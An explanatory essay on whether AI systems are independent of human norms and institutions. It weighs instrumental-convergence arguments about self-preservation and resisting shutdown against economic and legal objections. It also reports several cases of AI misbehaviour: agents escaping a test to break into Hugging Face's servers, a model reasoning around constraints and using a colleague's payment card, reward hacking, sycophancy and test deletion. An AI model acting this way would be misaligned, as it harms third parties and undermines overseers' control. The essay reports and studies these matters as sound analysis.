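# Are AI systems independent of human norms and institutions, and what would make them so?

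## What it means for an AI system to be independent of human norms and institutions

An AI system would be independent of human norms and institutions if human rules had no influence on what it did and no person or organisation could direct, fund, answer for or stop it. Writers on advanced AI tend to start from one of two opposite assumptions about how close AI systems are to that condition. Some arguments about catastrophic risk rely on the independence assumption, that an advanced system is an outsider with its own goals and deals with humanity much as a rival state would. Most law and policy is based on the embeddedness assumption, that an identifiable person or organisation runs, funds and answers for every system.

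Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give a careful version of the view that AI systems are outsiders to human institutions. They model humans and artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) as two players in a game. The AI needs only three properties: goals that differ somewhat from human goals, the ability to reason strategically, and moderate power to act in the world. Under present law, they argue, each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. But their AI player begins inside human institutions, as a company's property, and it has a reason to fight because its owner may lawfully switch it off or reprogram it. So the argument can apply to a system that has an owner, as long as the system has its own goals and can resist that owner.

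Legal definitions show the embeddedness assumption most clearly. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which defines the terms used in the European Union's AI Act, includes a "provider", who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and a "deployer", who uses it. Each must be a natural or legal person, a public authority or some other body. None of the article's 68 terms covers a system that nobody provides or deploys. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) compares the law's treatment of an erring algorithm to its treatment of a slip of the pen, where the author is bound by the mistake. He also thinks it has become harder to assume that a human is behind every digital act, now that a trading algorithm can erase a trillion dollars in market value in minutes.

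One can ask whether the independence assumption is true of current AI systems. The embeddedness assumption describes most commercial systems today reasonably well, so the question there is when it would fail. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats an AI with no identifiable human owner as the hardest case. But a failure of the embeddedness assumption would not by itself make the independence assumption true. If a fraudster runs an AI system through a shell company with no assets, the victims have nobody worth suing, but the system is still doing exactly what a human wants.

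### Models, agents and principals

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large amount of text, most of it written by people, to predict how a passage continues. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and decline some requests. By itself, a language model only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account, and gives it a goal to pursue over many steps.

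Cowen and Pearson (2026), in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, describe an agent as a "while loop", a script that repeatedly calls a language model. The script sends the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model replies with an action, such as opening a file. The script performs the action and sends back the result. This repeats until the model reports that the work is done. One script can call several models, and many scripts can call the same model, so it is often unclear where one agent ends and another begins. For this reason, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, treat "Which AI Did It?" as the first legal question about harm.

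A norm is a rule of conduct, written or unwritten, that a group expects its members to follow and criticises or punishes them for breaking. Many programmers, for example, expect a colleague to read a change before it goes live. An institution is a lasting arrangement of rules, roles and enforcement, such as a court, a market, a firm or a state. The economist Douglass North, whose account *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) adopts, used "institution" for both, with laws as the formal constraints and norms as the informal ones. Separating the two terms is useful for AI because a system can learn norms from its training data without any institution controlling it, and a bank can tightly control a program that has learned no norms.

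A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) traces the term to the common law of agency, in which one person agrees to have another act for her while keeping a right to control what the other does. Both parties to that relationship are persons. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* reports that no jurisdiction treats an AI agent as a legal person, and describes AI agents as tools whose actions the law attributes to their owners. The legal meaning of "agent" therefore only partly fits AI, though "principal" carries over fairly well.

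### Autonomy in a task

An AI agent has autonomy in a task when no person approves each step. Independence requires much more: no person or institution can direct the system, fund it, answer for it or stop it. The two are easy to confuse, partly because official language also blurs them. *Recital 12*, an explanatory passage of the EU's AI Act, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", which amounts only to autonomy in a task.

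Under American law, a program can make a contract without human review, and that contract can still bind a person. Baker McKenzie's *Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026) explains that the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act or respond "without review or action by an individual". A court may not refuse to enforce a contract merely because such a program made it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract.

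*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup whose founder hands the market research, product prototype and investor pitch to a team of AI agents that work without human oversight. One agent might scrape websites in violation of their terms of service, and another might exaggerate a forecast to investors. Kolt thinks it could be difficult to hold the founder liable for these actions. But the founder still set the goals, and a founder who also pays the bills can shut down the business by closing an account.

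The distinction also matters to the risk argument. Salib and Goldstein write that legal frameworks designed to hold humans accountable will fail once AIs can operate without human oversight. But operating without oversight is only autonomy, and the law already handles much of that. An employer, for example, can be liable for what employees do unsupervised. Their conclusion seems to also require that the owner could not make the system behave, no matter how large a penalty a court threatened. That may become true, but it is a claim about control, and evidence that agents can work unsupervised for increasingly long periods does not establish it.

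Autonomy does make accountability harder, though. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the responsible person as liable for the agent's acts but absent when it acts. The agent works at machine speed in many copies, liability comes afterwards, and the agent can create other agents without anyone recording on whose authority they act. *Operational Agency* (2026) points to a related gap in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Tort law is designed for simple tools under a person's control and highly autonomous actors that are legal persons, but an AI agent can be highly autonomous and have no legal status.

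### Breaking a rule and being untouched by it

An AI agent that breaks a rule may still be influenced by it. A tax evader, for example, commits a norm violation, but the law shapes nearly everything about how she does it. She keeps a second set of books, splits up her deposits and prepares a story for the auditor, and if the tax code changed, her conduct would change too. Conduct is norm-independent when the rule has no influence on it. A fox that takes a hen from a farmyard would do the same if the law no longer treated poultry as property.

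*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) observes that the law does not presume that every citizen obeys it, and it models a law-following AI on a generally law-abiding professional who occasionally commits a violation and faces detection and sanctions. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) instead compares AI to non-human animals, arguing that granting legal personality or liability would be equally meaningless for both. Much policy depends on which comparison is more accurate. Better training and heavier penalties might improve a system that resembles the professional, but a system that resembles an animal would have to be contained.

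A tax evader who has no respect for tax law but fears an audit is still influenced by the law, through the auditor. Similarly, an AI system that followed a rule only when it detected monitoring would not be independent of norms, but its compliance would depend almost entirely on whoever monitored it. An observer can't tell from one breach whether a system is independent of a rule or still influenced by it. To find out, someone has to vary the rule or the monitoring and see whether the system's behavior changes.

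### Five ties

What holds an AI system inside human society is a set of ties rather than a single one:

- Learned norms are the rules of conduct that the system has absorbed from human writing and from later training.
- Human direction means that somebody sets the system's goals, gives it access to things and can call it off.
- Money is a tie so long as somebody else has to pay for the system to run.
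- Physical supply covers the computers and the electricity, which somebody owns and can cut off.
- Legal responsibility means that somebody answers in court for what the system does.

An ordinary case shows all five at once. A freight company subscribes to a coding agent similar to Anthropic's Claude Code, which Kolt cites as an agent that can do tasks typically left to skilled software engineers. One evening an engineer asks it to fix a fault in the invoicing system and goes home. Overnight, without anyone approving any of the steps, the agent reads the code, finds the fault, rewrites two files, runs the tests and leaves the result for her to review.

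The vendor trained the agent's underlying model on text and code that people wrote. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) argues that language models make sense most of the time purely because sensible people produced so much of the data, and that a model fed a billion documents stating that 2+2=5 would start to repeat it. If so, the agent's good habits, such as running the tests before it reports success, come largely from human programmers. The agent can also break these habits, as a lazy colleague might, by quietly deleting a test because it keeps failing.

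The engineer assigns the work, and her employer decides which files the agent may touch and can revoke its passwords. The employer also pays for every call to a commercial model, and Dignum and Dignum warn that these charges can quickly reach a few hundred dollars a month. If the company's card expires, the work stops. The agent has no savings to cover the charges because, as Cowen and Pearson note, AI agents cannot legally hold assets.

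The model runs in a data centre that the vendor owns or rents, and the invoicing code runs on machines that the freight company controls. Either party can cut the agent off without asking the other.

If the repaired system sent one customer's bills to another, the customers would sue the freight company, which might try to pass the loss on to the vendor. In California, neither company could defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code bars that defence for any defendant who developed, modified or used the system, though defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

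Each of these ties can weaken while the others hold. If the company switches to a model that it can retrain itself, and the retraining removes some of the caution the developer had instilled, only the learned norms have weakened. If the engineer resigns and nobody takes over her queue, the agent may go on closing requests whose results no one reads. Human direction has then lapsed, but the company still pays, supplies the machines and answers for the damage. If the company runs the model on its own hardware, the vendor can no longer switch it off, but the company still can. If the agent sold bug fixes to outside customers and the fees covered its costs, it would depend less on the company's money. The extreme case is the self-sovereign agent, which can fund and continue its own operation without a human sponsor. Or the company could move the agent into a subsidiary with no assets. Cowen and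 Pearson count such shells, along with owners who die and very long chains of sub-agents, among the ways an agent could become "untethered", so that nobody can usefully trace its acts to an accountable person or institution.

The same unevenness appeared in a real case in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Cowen and Pearson call this a crime and add that Hugging Face would have a clear target if it wanted to sue. The agents broke a rule that nearly every human programmer knows, but OpenAI was as clearly legally responsible for them as it would be for any other software it ran.

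People could also lose influence while all five ties formally remain, through gradual disempowerment, in which institutions stop needing human labour, money or consent. Some of the ties also support others. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) warns that if humans had no way to sanction machines, the machines' norms might drift away from human values, so a failure of direction or law could eventually weaken learned norms too. Money and physical supply are even more closely linked. An agent with its own money would have to spend it on computing power, hardware and energy, and Cowen and Pearson point out that humans sell all three, for human money, through channels visible to human legal systems.

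## Why some risk arguments place advanced AI outside society, and the objections

The independence assumption is usually the conclusion of an argument about what a very capable AI system would do. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed that argument between 2008 and 2014, before the current kind of language model existed. It has four premises:

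1. A sufficiently capable AI system takes whatever actions best achieve its goal.
2. That goal could be almost anything, because greater intelligence does not bring better goals with it.
3. For almost any goal, it helps to stay in operation and to acquire resources.
4. A system with a decisive advantage over everyone else has no need to bargain with people or obey them.

Someone could accept the first three premises and still expect an AI system to follow human laws. Only the fourth premise places the system outside human institutions.

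### How almost any goal leads to self-preservation

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still cause harm. His best-known example is a robot built only to win chess games, and his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, explains the reasoning. The robot can't win games after its owner switches it off, so if it could foresee this, it would try to stop the owner. Extra computing power would help it win, so it would also break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. It could do all this without malice, because its goal gives no weight to the people it hurts.

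Omohundro thought that this would hold for any design, from neural networks to theorem provers, as long as the system takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Real software is messier than that, so he also had to explain why a messy system would become a consistent one. His answer was that inconsistency is expensive. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle, and anyone who notices can make money from her. According to a theorem in economics, an agent avoids such losses only if it acts as though it had a utility function, U, which gives each outcome o a number, and always chose the action a with the highest expected utility:

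Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability that the agent assigns to outcome o if it takes action a, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Omohundro expected that a system able to rewrite its own code would remove its inconsistencies before anyone exploited them. It would also protect its utility function, because an agent that loves books, for example, would serve that goal badly if someone reprogrammed it to burn them. He called these tendencies "drives" and thought they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he was describing a default that careful design might change.

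Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the argument into two theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This narrow definition protects the thesis from the objection that a truly intelligent being would see what is right and do it. Even if moral truths exist and would motivate any fully rational agent, a system could be excellent at planning but unable to grasp them.

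Under the instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents will probably pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these goals are useful for a wide range of final goals. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest final goal doesn't necessarily limit how many resources a system would acquire. A system that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but the system would continue if no other action had a higher expected utility.

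Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the paperclip example famous. In a passage that Thompson quotes in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), an AI system whose final goal is to maximise paperclip production converts the Earth, and then growing parts of the observable universe, into paperclips. Bostrom describes existential catastrophe as "a plausible default outcome" of creating a superintelligence, a machine that can outperform the best human brains in practically every field.

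### Where institutions drop out

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for a reason that shows how much the argument depends on circumstances. Nobody would say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, he writes, though filing taxes is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies because it averts trouble. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximiser would file its tax return on time if a tax authority could find and fine it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's website, lists trade alongside manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways a system might take other people's resources. The first three premises don't imply that a system would choose theft over trade, because that choice depends on the disadvantages of each for the system.

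The fourth premise implies that an AI would lose little by stealing. Bostrom considers a "singleton", a superintelligent agent with no significant rivals or opposition, which could therefore set global policy alone. He thinks the first superintelligence might gain such a decisive advantage. An agent that cares only about its own goal obeys a court to gain its protection or avoid its penalties. A singleton would not need the protection or fear the penalties, so the court's rules would not influence it. Bostrom imagines a system whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people as long as that produced more decimals, and turn on them as soon as it expected to produce more by destroying them.

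He also qualifies the argument by saying that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to expand. A superintelligence unsure whether it had rivals would, he says, face strategic considerations that nobody fully understands.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. Their universe consists of n regions, each in some state s. At every step an agent chooses an action in each region, and the resources that it allots to a region determine which actions it can take there. Its utility is a sum over the regions:

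U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent chooses the feasible plan whose final state has the highest total. If the term for a region is constant, the agent has no preference about what happens in that region, even if people live there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region that gains new resources and eventually replaces any it uses. Their example is building solar panels, which takes energy that the panels later replace. They prove that if an agent's overall plan gathers nothing from a region to which it is indifferent, and the agent has enough spare resources for a cheap lunch there, adding the cheap lunch makes the overall plan no worse. If the new resources would also allow something valuable elsewhere, the plan improves. So the agent gains nothing by leaving the region alone and often has a reason to exploit it. It will trade with the people there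 only as long as trade brings in more than the agent could take by force or other means.

The proofs are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, and the results depend mostly on how the model is set up. The model contains a single agent, and humans could appear only as part of a region's state. The agent's actions in one region can affect other regions only through its stock of resources. The equations don't allow a theft in one region to make the agent lose what it holds in another, as happens when a court freezes a thief's bank account. A model with such penalties could give a different result for any system weak enough to suffer them.

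### Would a powerful system still trade?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares were partly replying to writers who expected capable systems to behave well out of self-interest. Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal, so intelligent systems would have to become ethical. Hall had made a similar argument based on the gains from trade. Tipler thought resources were so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

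Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, has since worked out the case for trade in detail. He grants that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) may care nothing for human welfare. In his example, the ASI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It receives a payoff of E if it buys the zinc and a larger payoff, S, if it steals the zinc and nobody reacts. If people punish the theft, perhaps by capping the ASI's electricity or revoking its internet access, it loses P. So S > E > −P. People lose H if they let the theft go and C if they punish it.

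The ASI moves first, so it has to predict how people will respond. If people would lose less by enforcing the law (C) than they lose from the theft (H), they will punish the theft, and the ASI does better to buy. If C is larger than H, they will leave the theft unpunished, and the ASI steals. The ASI's goal and its indifference to people are the same in both cases, so whether it steals depends only on which loss is larger.

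Thompson then considers cases where people cannot punish the ASI. If they can flee to a rival ASI, the local one takes less from them, because driving them away would reduce its future income. If they have nowhere to go but the ASI is patient, it takes only part of what they produce, as a rational autocrat would, so that there is something to take next year. In the bleakest case, the ASI has no long-term stake in humanity. People can still threaten to produce only enough to live on, and since the ASI can't steal goods that do not yet exist, it may have to pay for them in advance. Thompson adapts this case from a study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot impose credible penalties, they have nowhere to go, and the ASI is short-sighted.

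Once the punishment is gone, though, people are safe only because they produce something that the ASI cannot get more cheaply without them. An ASI with its own mining robots would lose nothing if every human miner went on strike, and it might value the land under a town more than the town's output. Bostrom's singleton, with mature technology and free use of matter and energy, is roughly in that position. Thompson's objection therefore makes the fourth premise much more demanding, because the system must be stronger than people and also have little use for their work.

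The rational autocrat is a strange case under the definitions used so far, because no law would bind it and no one could direct it, yet it would still depend on human labour. People might survive under it, but their institutions would no longer control it.

### Whether a trained system's goals are random draws

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Concluding that a dangerous combination is likely requires a further claim about how AI systems come to have goals. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary co-written by Peter Salib, describes the claim that the classic argument uses. That argument treats an AI system's final goal as a random draw from all possible goals and assumes that few of them are compatible with human survival.

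Developers train a language model to imitate human text rather than drawing its goals at random, so one would expect its goals and reasoning to approximate those of the people it imitates. According to the commentary, language models mostly seem to have vaguely human-like goals in conversation and do not appear to be maximisers of any kind. Developers got this passable imitation of ordinary human values largely as a side effect of predicting text, which counts against Bostrom's guess that a machine that cared only about the decimals of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one with humane values.

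Bostrom lists inheritance as one of three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. A system created directly from a human template, such as a detailed emulation of a brain, might keep that person's motivations, though he warned that copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them. Training on human text is also a kind of inheritance, but a much looser one.

The best reply to the objection builds on that warning. Reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before answering, begin as ordinary language models. A second phase of training then rewards correct answers in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. The commentary compares this phase to the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself and found strategies that human players consider alien. If imitation gave language models human-like goals,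 training that rewards results could make those goals less human-like, though experiments are needed to show how much.

Human-like goals would not be enough to make AI systems safe, since humans also fight over scarce resources, from petty crime to world wars. Salib and his co-author therefore expect strategic competition between people and AI systems, and propose giving sufficiently capable systems the right to make contracts, hold property and bring certain lawsuits. Their proposal assumes that institutions could still influence such systems through the systems' interests, contrary to the fourth premise.

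The commentary also reports two objections to the third premise. J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, examined some of Bostrom's claims in 2024. He found "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thought it a great exaggeration to call catastrophe the default. Salib argued in the same year that a rational AI system might decline to build a more powerful successor because it could not be sure that the successor would share its goals. Bostrom's convergent goals of becoming more intelligent and keeping the same final goals would then conflict. Omohundro had noticed this danger and expected a system to study itself closely before changing anything, but he did not expect it to stop making changes. The conflict matters because self-improvement is one of the main ways a system might gain a decisive advantage.

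### Large models as social technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) rejects the first premise for today's large models, arguing that it is a mistake to view them primarily as intelligent agents. The paper compares them to writing, print and internet search, which let people use information that others have accumulated, and to markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganise that information. A price, for example, compresses a great deal of knowledge about supply and demand into one number, so buyers and sellers can act on it without understanding how anyone makes the product. A large model compresses a vast body of text in a similarly useful but imperfect way.

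On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers during training, so it would make little sense to ask whether the system stands outside society. Farrell and Shalizi restate the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* and call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

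But Omohundro's argument requires only a system that selects actions in pursuit of a goal, as an AI agent does. The system need not be self-motivated, and his chess robot has exactly the goal its builder gave it. Farrell and colleagues compare large models to a library catalogue, but a catalogue would not start breaking into computers if someone gave it a goal and a list of tools. They accept that artificial agents with human-like capacities are possible in principle, though in March 2025 they considered all such systems very far off. The objection is therefore persuasive for a model that only produces text but much weaker for an agent built around one.

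Farrell and colleagues' comparison with markets also gives some support to the risk arguments. Markets regularly produce outcomes that no participant wants and no government can easily prevent, even though a market is not an agent with plans of its own. Farrell and colleagues give the example of the 2008 financial crisis, which followed years in which central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to housing. The restraints on earlier social technologies, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, came only after sustained effort by people inside and outside those industries. So even if large models are only social technologies, people could still lose control of what the models do.

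### Organisations that keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues against the idea that an AI system could gain a decisive advantage quickly. It distinguishes inventing new AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting those products. It predicts that adoption will take decades because it depends on organisations, which change slowly. Factory owners got little benefit from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because they first had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

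Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individual people will behave or fare, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. One cautionary case is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because its developers had let it use information that would not be available in time, namely whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Regulators can also step in after a failure, as they did with circuit breakers on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control of advanced AI, and expect controlling it to become a growing part of many jobs.

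This explains well why a hospital will not hand its wards to an AI system next year, but it is less convincing as an answer to Bostrom, for two reasons. First, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome, while the catastrophe argument can matter even if the catastrophe is fairly unlikely. Second, they locate the risks mainly in deployment rather than development, but slow adoption by customers does little to limit what a system can do while its developer is testing it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers did so during an evaluation.

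In the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025), Milton Mueller calls such intelligence an "illusion" that distorts and distracts digital governance. Someone who doubts that AI systems are becoming autonomous might object that the evidence comes only from laboratory tests, and that any system outside the laboratory would still face economic and physical limits.

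The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began in a test, but the servers belonged to a real company that had no part in it. After this and the other test incidents of that year, critics can no longer say that AI systems exceed their limits only in contrived settings where nothing outside the laboratory is at stake.

The point about economic and physical limits is stronger. OpenAI was running the agents in the Hugging Face incident, and they were working on a test it had set. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can commit a serious norm violation in the real world, but poor evidence that they can support themselves. The fourth premise requires something much closer to an agent that nobody can switch off, and an agent that breaks into a server is still a long way from that.

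Economic and physical limits are weaker against an AI that steals computing power, as Omohundro's chess robot does by breaking into other machines. The price of computing restrains only a system that has to pay for it, and the owner of a data centre can cut off only the programs she knows about. These limits would therefore hold against theft only to the extent that people can detect and stop it.

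### Which scenarios need an independent AI

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways in which AI could lead to human extinction or permanently collapse humanity's prospects. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe. The paperclip maximiser is the standard example, and Kasirzadeh notes that views of this kind often depend on Bostrom's two theses. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions build up and weaken the systems society relies on, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

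The smaller disruptions are familiar: disinformation, cyber attacks, manipulation, mass surveillance, discrimination and the displacement of workers. Each can come from an obedient AI system that an ordinary organization owns and funds. A lender's model might reject good applicants from one district, and a political consultant might use another model to flood the same district with fake news reports. Neither harm requires a system that resists human control or has goals of its own. Kasirzadeh worries that such harms interact, so that people who no longer trust the news or the bank also respond badly to the next emergency. Gradual disempowerment does not require a disobedient system either.

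The objections to the independence assumption therefore would not refute the accumulative hypothesis even if they all succeeded, and some of them support it. If Farrell and colleagues are right that large models resemble markets and bureaucracies, one should expect the models to cause the kind of widespread, unplanned damage that those institutions have sometimes caused.

A sudden catastrophe does not always require an independent AI. If a person ordered an AI system to design a lethal virus and then released the virus, the event could be as abrupt as any takeover, even though the system had followed human direction throughout. But for an AI system itself to take over, it must have a goal that conflicts with what people want, and people must be unable to stop it by withholding money, electricity or legal permission.

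The two paths can also combine. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opponents, and courts, regulators and companies weakened by years of smaller failures would be easier to ignore. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis does not require superintelligence, but in the society she describes, an AI system would need less power before it could stop bargaining and obeying.

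## How AI systems learn human norms, and when they break them

Learned norms are the only one of the five ties that developers build into the model itself. They restrain the model only if they change what it does, whereas a bank can close an account without the system's cooperation. A model gets its norms from four sources, each supplied by different people: the text it is first trained on, later training on judgements of its work, documents in which the developer describes good conduct, and the instructions of whoever deploys it.

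### Whose norms enter, and what goes wrong

A model trained to predict text absorbs the norms of whoever wrote most of it. Dignum and Dignum think learning norms this way works less well on contested subjects such as climate change and vaccines, where people who dislike the scientific answer can write more than the scientists. They also warn that a system can produce what a person would write without working as a person does. In one example, an agent has to make an appointment with someone who is unavailable, so it makes one with somebody else who is free. No human secretary needs a rule against this, so few people would have written one down.

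In the next stage, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a scoring function r to their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The developer then trains the model to give answers that score highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues tested an early version of the method that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another roughly 73% of the time. The model therefore learned the norms of a small hired group working from a company's guidelines. Developers now also use AI models as judges, which brings in whatever norms the judging model has learned.

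This kind of training rewards what people approve of, which is not always good conduct. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively. It later explained that a new training signal, based partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

Agents also train on tasks that a program marks automatically, and the norms they learn there come from the marking scheme. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of models, reported searching its training records for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it. For Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, an automatic classifier flagged 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests would not check. In another episode,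 the model had no payment card, so it used a colleague's to buy a ticket, reasoning that this was only a test environment.

The rate did not rise during training, so Anthropic doubts that its tasks taught the habit directly. But it also trained a version of another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to exploit faulty marking. In a simplified simulation of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This suggests that a model rewarded for exploiting faulty marking can learn to misbehave in other ways too.

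Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution mostly explains values and the reasons for them and asks Claude to use judgement, but it also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's rules override those of a business that builds a product on the model, and the business's instructions override the user's. In both cases a private company decides for a very large number of people what counts as good conduct.

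These documents influence a model only through training, and commercial pressure can affect the training. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one partly on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and on those tasks it rewarded only accepting failure. It trained the other without these tasks and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on tests of its conduct, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now calls the removal of those tasks a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on more of them had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, where 10 is worst, while the chosen version had a median of 4.

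The deployer's instructions come last, and they usually fail by leaving something out. Dignum and Dignum suggest that an agent that has booked sensible flights to one conference may, for the next, book a return flight on the morning of the last day because it is on sale. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a more serious omission in a cybersecurity test. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training in how to behave) needed that instruction.

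### Why nobody can write down all the norms

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that such gaps are unavoidable. They compared the reward that an AI system learns to maximise to a contract between an employer and a worker. Contracts are always incomplete because the parties can't foresee every situation, describing the ones they do foresee takes time and money, and some of what they care about, such as tact, is hard to prove in court.

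One of their examples is a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human worker's contract probably doesn't mention vases either, but culture and law fill in the missing terms. She walks around the vase because she knows that her employer would object and that other people would take the employer's side.

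The employer could add a penalty for broken vases, but that would protect only vases. Economists who study jobs with several duties have found a more general problem. If an employer can measure a worker's output but not how carefully the worker does the job, a large bonus for output draws effort away from care, and a smaller bonus may serve the employer better. Anthropic applies a similar remedy when it gives a model impossible tasks and rewards it for stopping. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had the more ambitious goal of building AI systems that, like the worker, can work out the missing terms from the norms of the community around them.

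*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, by Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues, gives a further reason to doubt that a complete list of norms could exist. They argue that appropriate conduct depends on the setting and the role, is partly arbitrary, and changes as people reward some conduct and punish other conduct. A joke that suits a comedy club may be unacceptable from a customer service desk. People also follow and enforce many norms without being able to state them. A system would have to learn these norms from examples and from how people react, and keep learning as the norms changed.

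Dignum and Dignum point out that today's language-model agents contain no explicit model of norms, roles or institutions. They suggest starting instead from a traditional software agent and letting a language model fill in particular parts. Such an agent can tell when to give up. For example, if it has checked every reasonable route from Amsterdam to Paris without success, it stops rather than booking a flight through Rome. An explicit rule for giving up would have been useful in several of the 2026 incidents, where agents kept going after their task had become impossible. This design makes it easier to check which norms are missing, but somebody still has to write them, and Dignum and Dignum accept that a traditional agent also gives bad results when its user forgets something.

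### Predicting approval and acting on it

The worker in the vase example predicts that people would disapprove, and the prediction changes her route. A system can make the same prediction without changing what it does, just as a burglar can usually predict what the neighbours would think and still break in. A system predicts a group's approval if it can correctly report what the group would think of an act. Approval moves the system if a change in what the group would accept changes what the system does, even when its goal favours the opposite.

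Language models are very good at predicting which behaviours people will consider appropriate. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, asked people and models to rate the appropriateness of behaviours in 555 everyday scenarios, then measured how close each came to the average human rating. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came closer than every human participant. In a second study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%. The models tended to make the same mistakes, which would matter if one model were judging another's conduct. The measure also favours anyone whose views are close to the average, and an average hides disagreement within the group.

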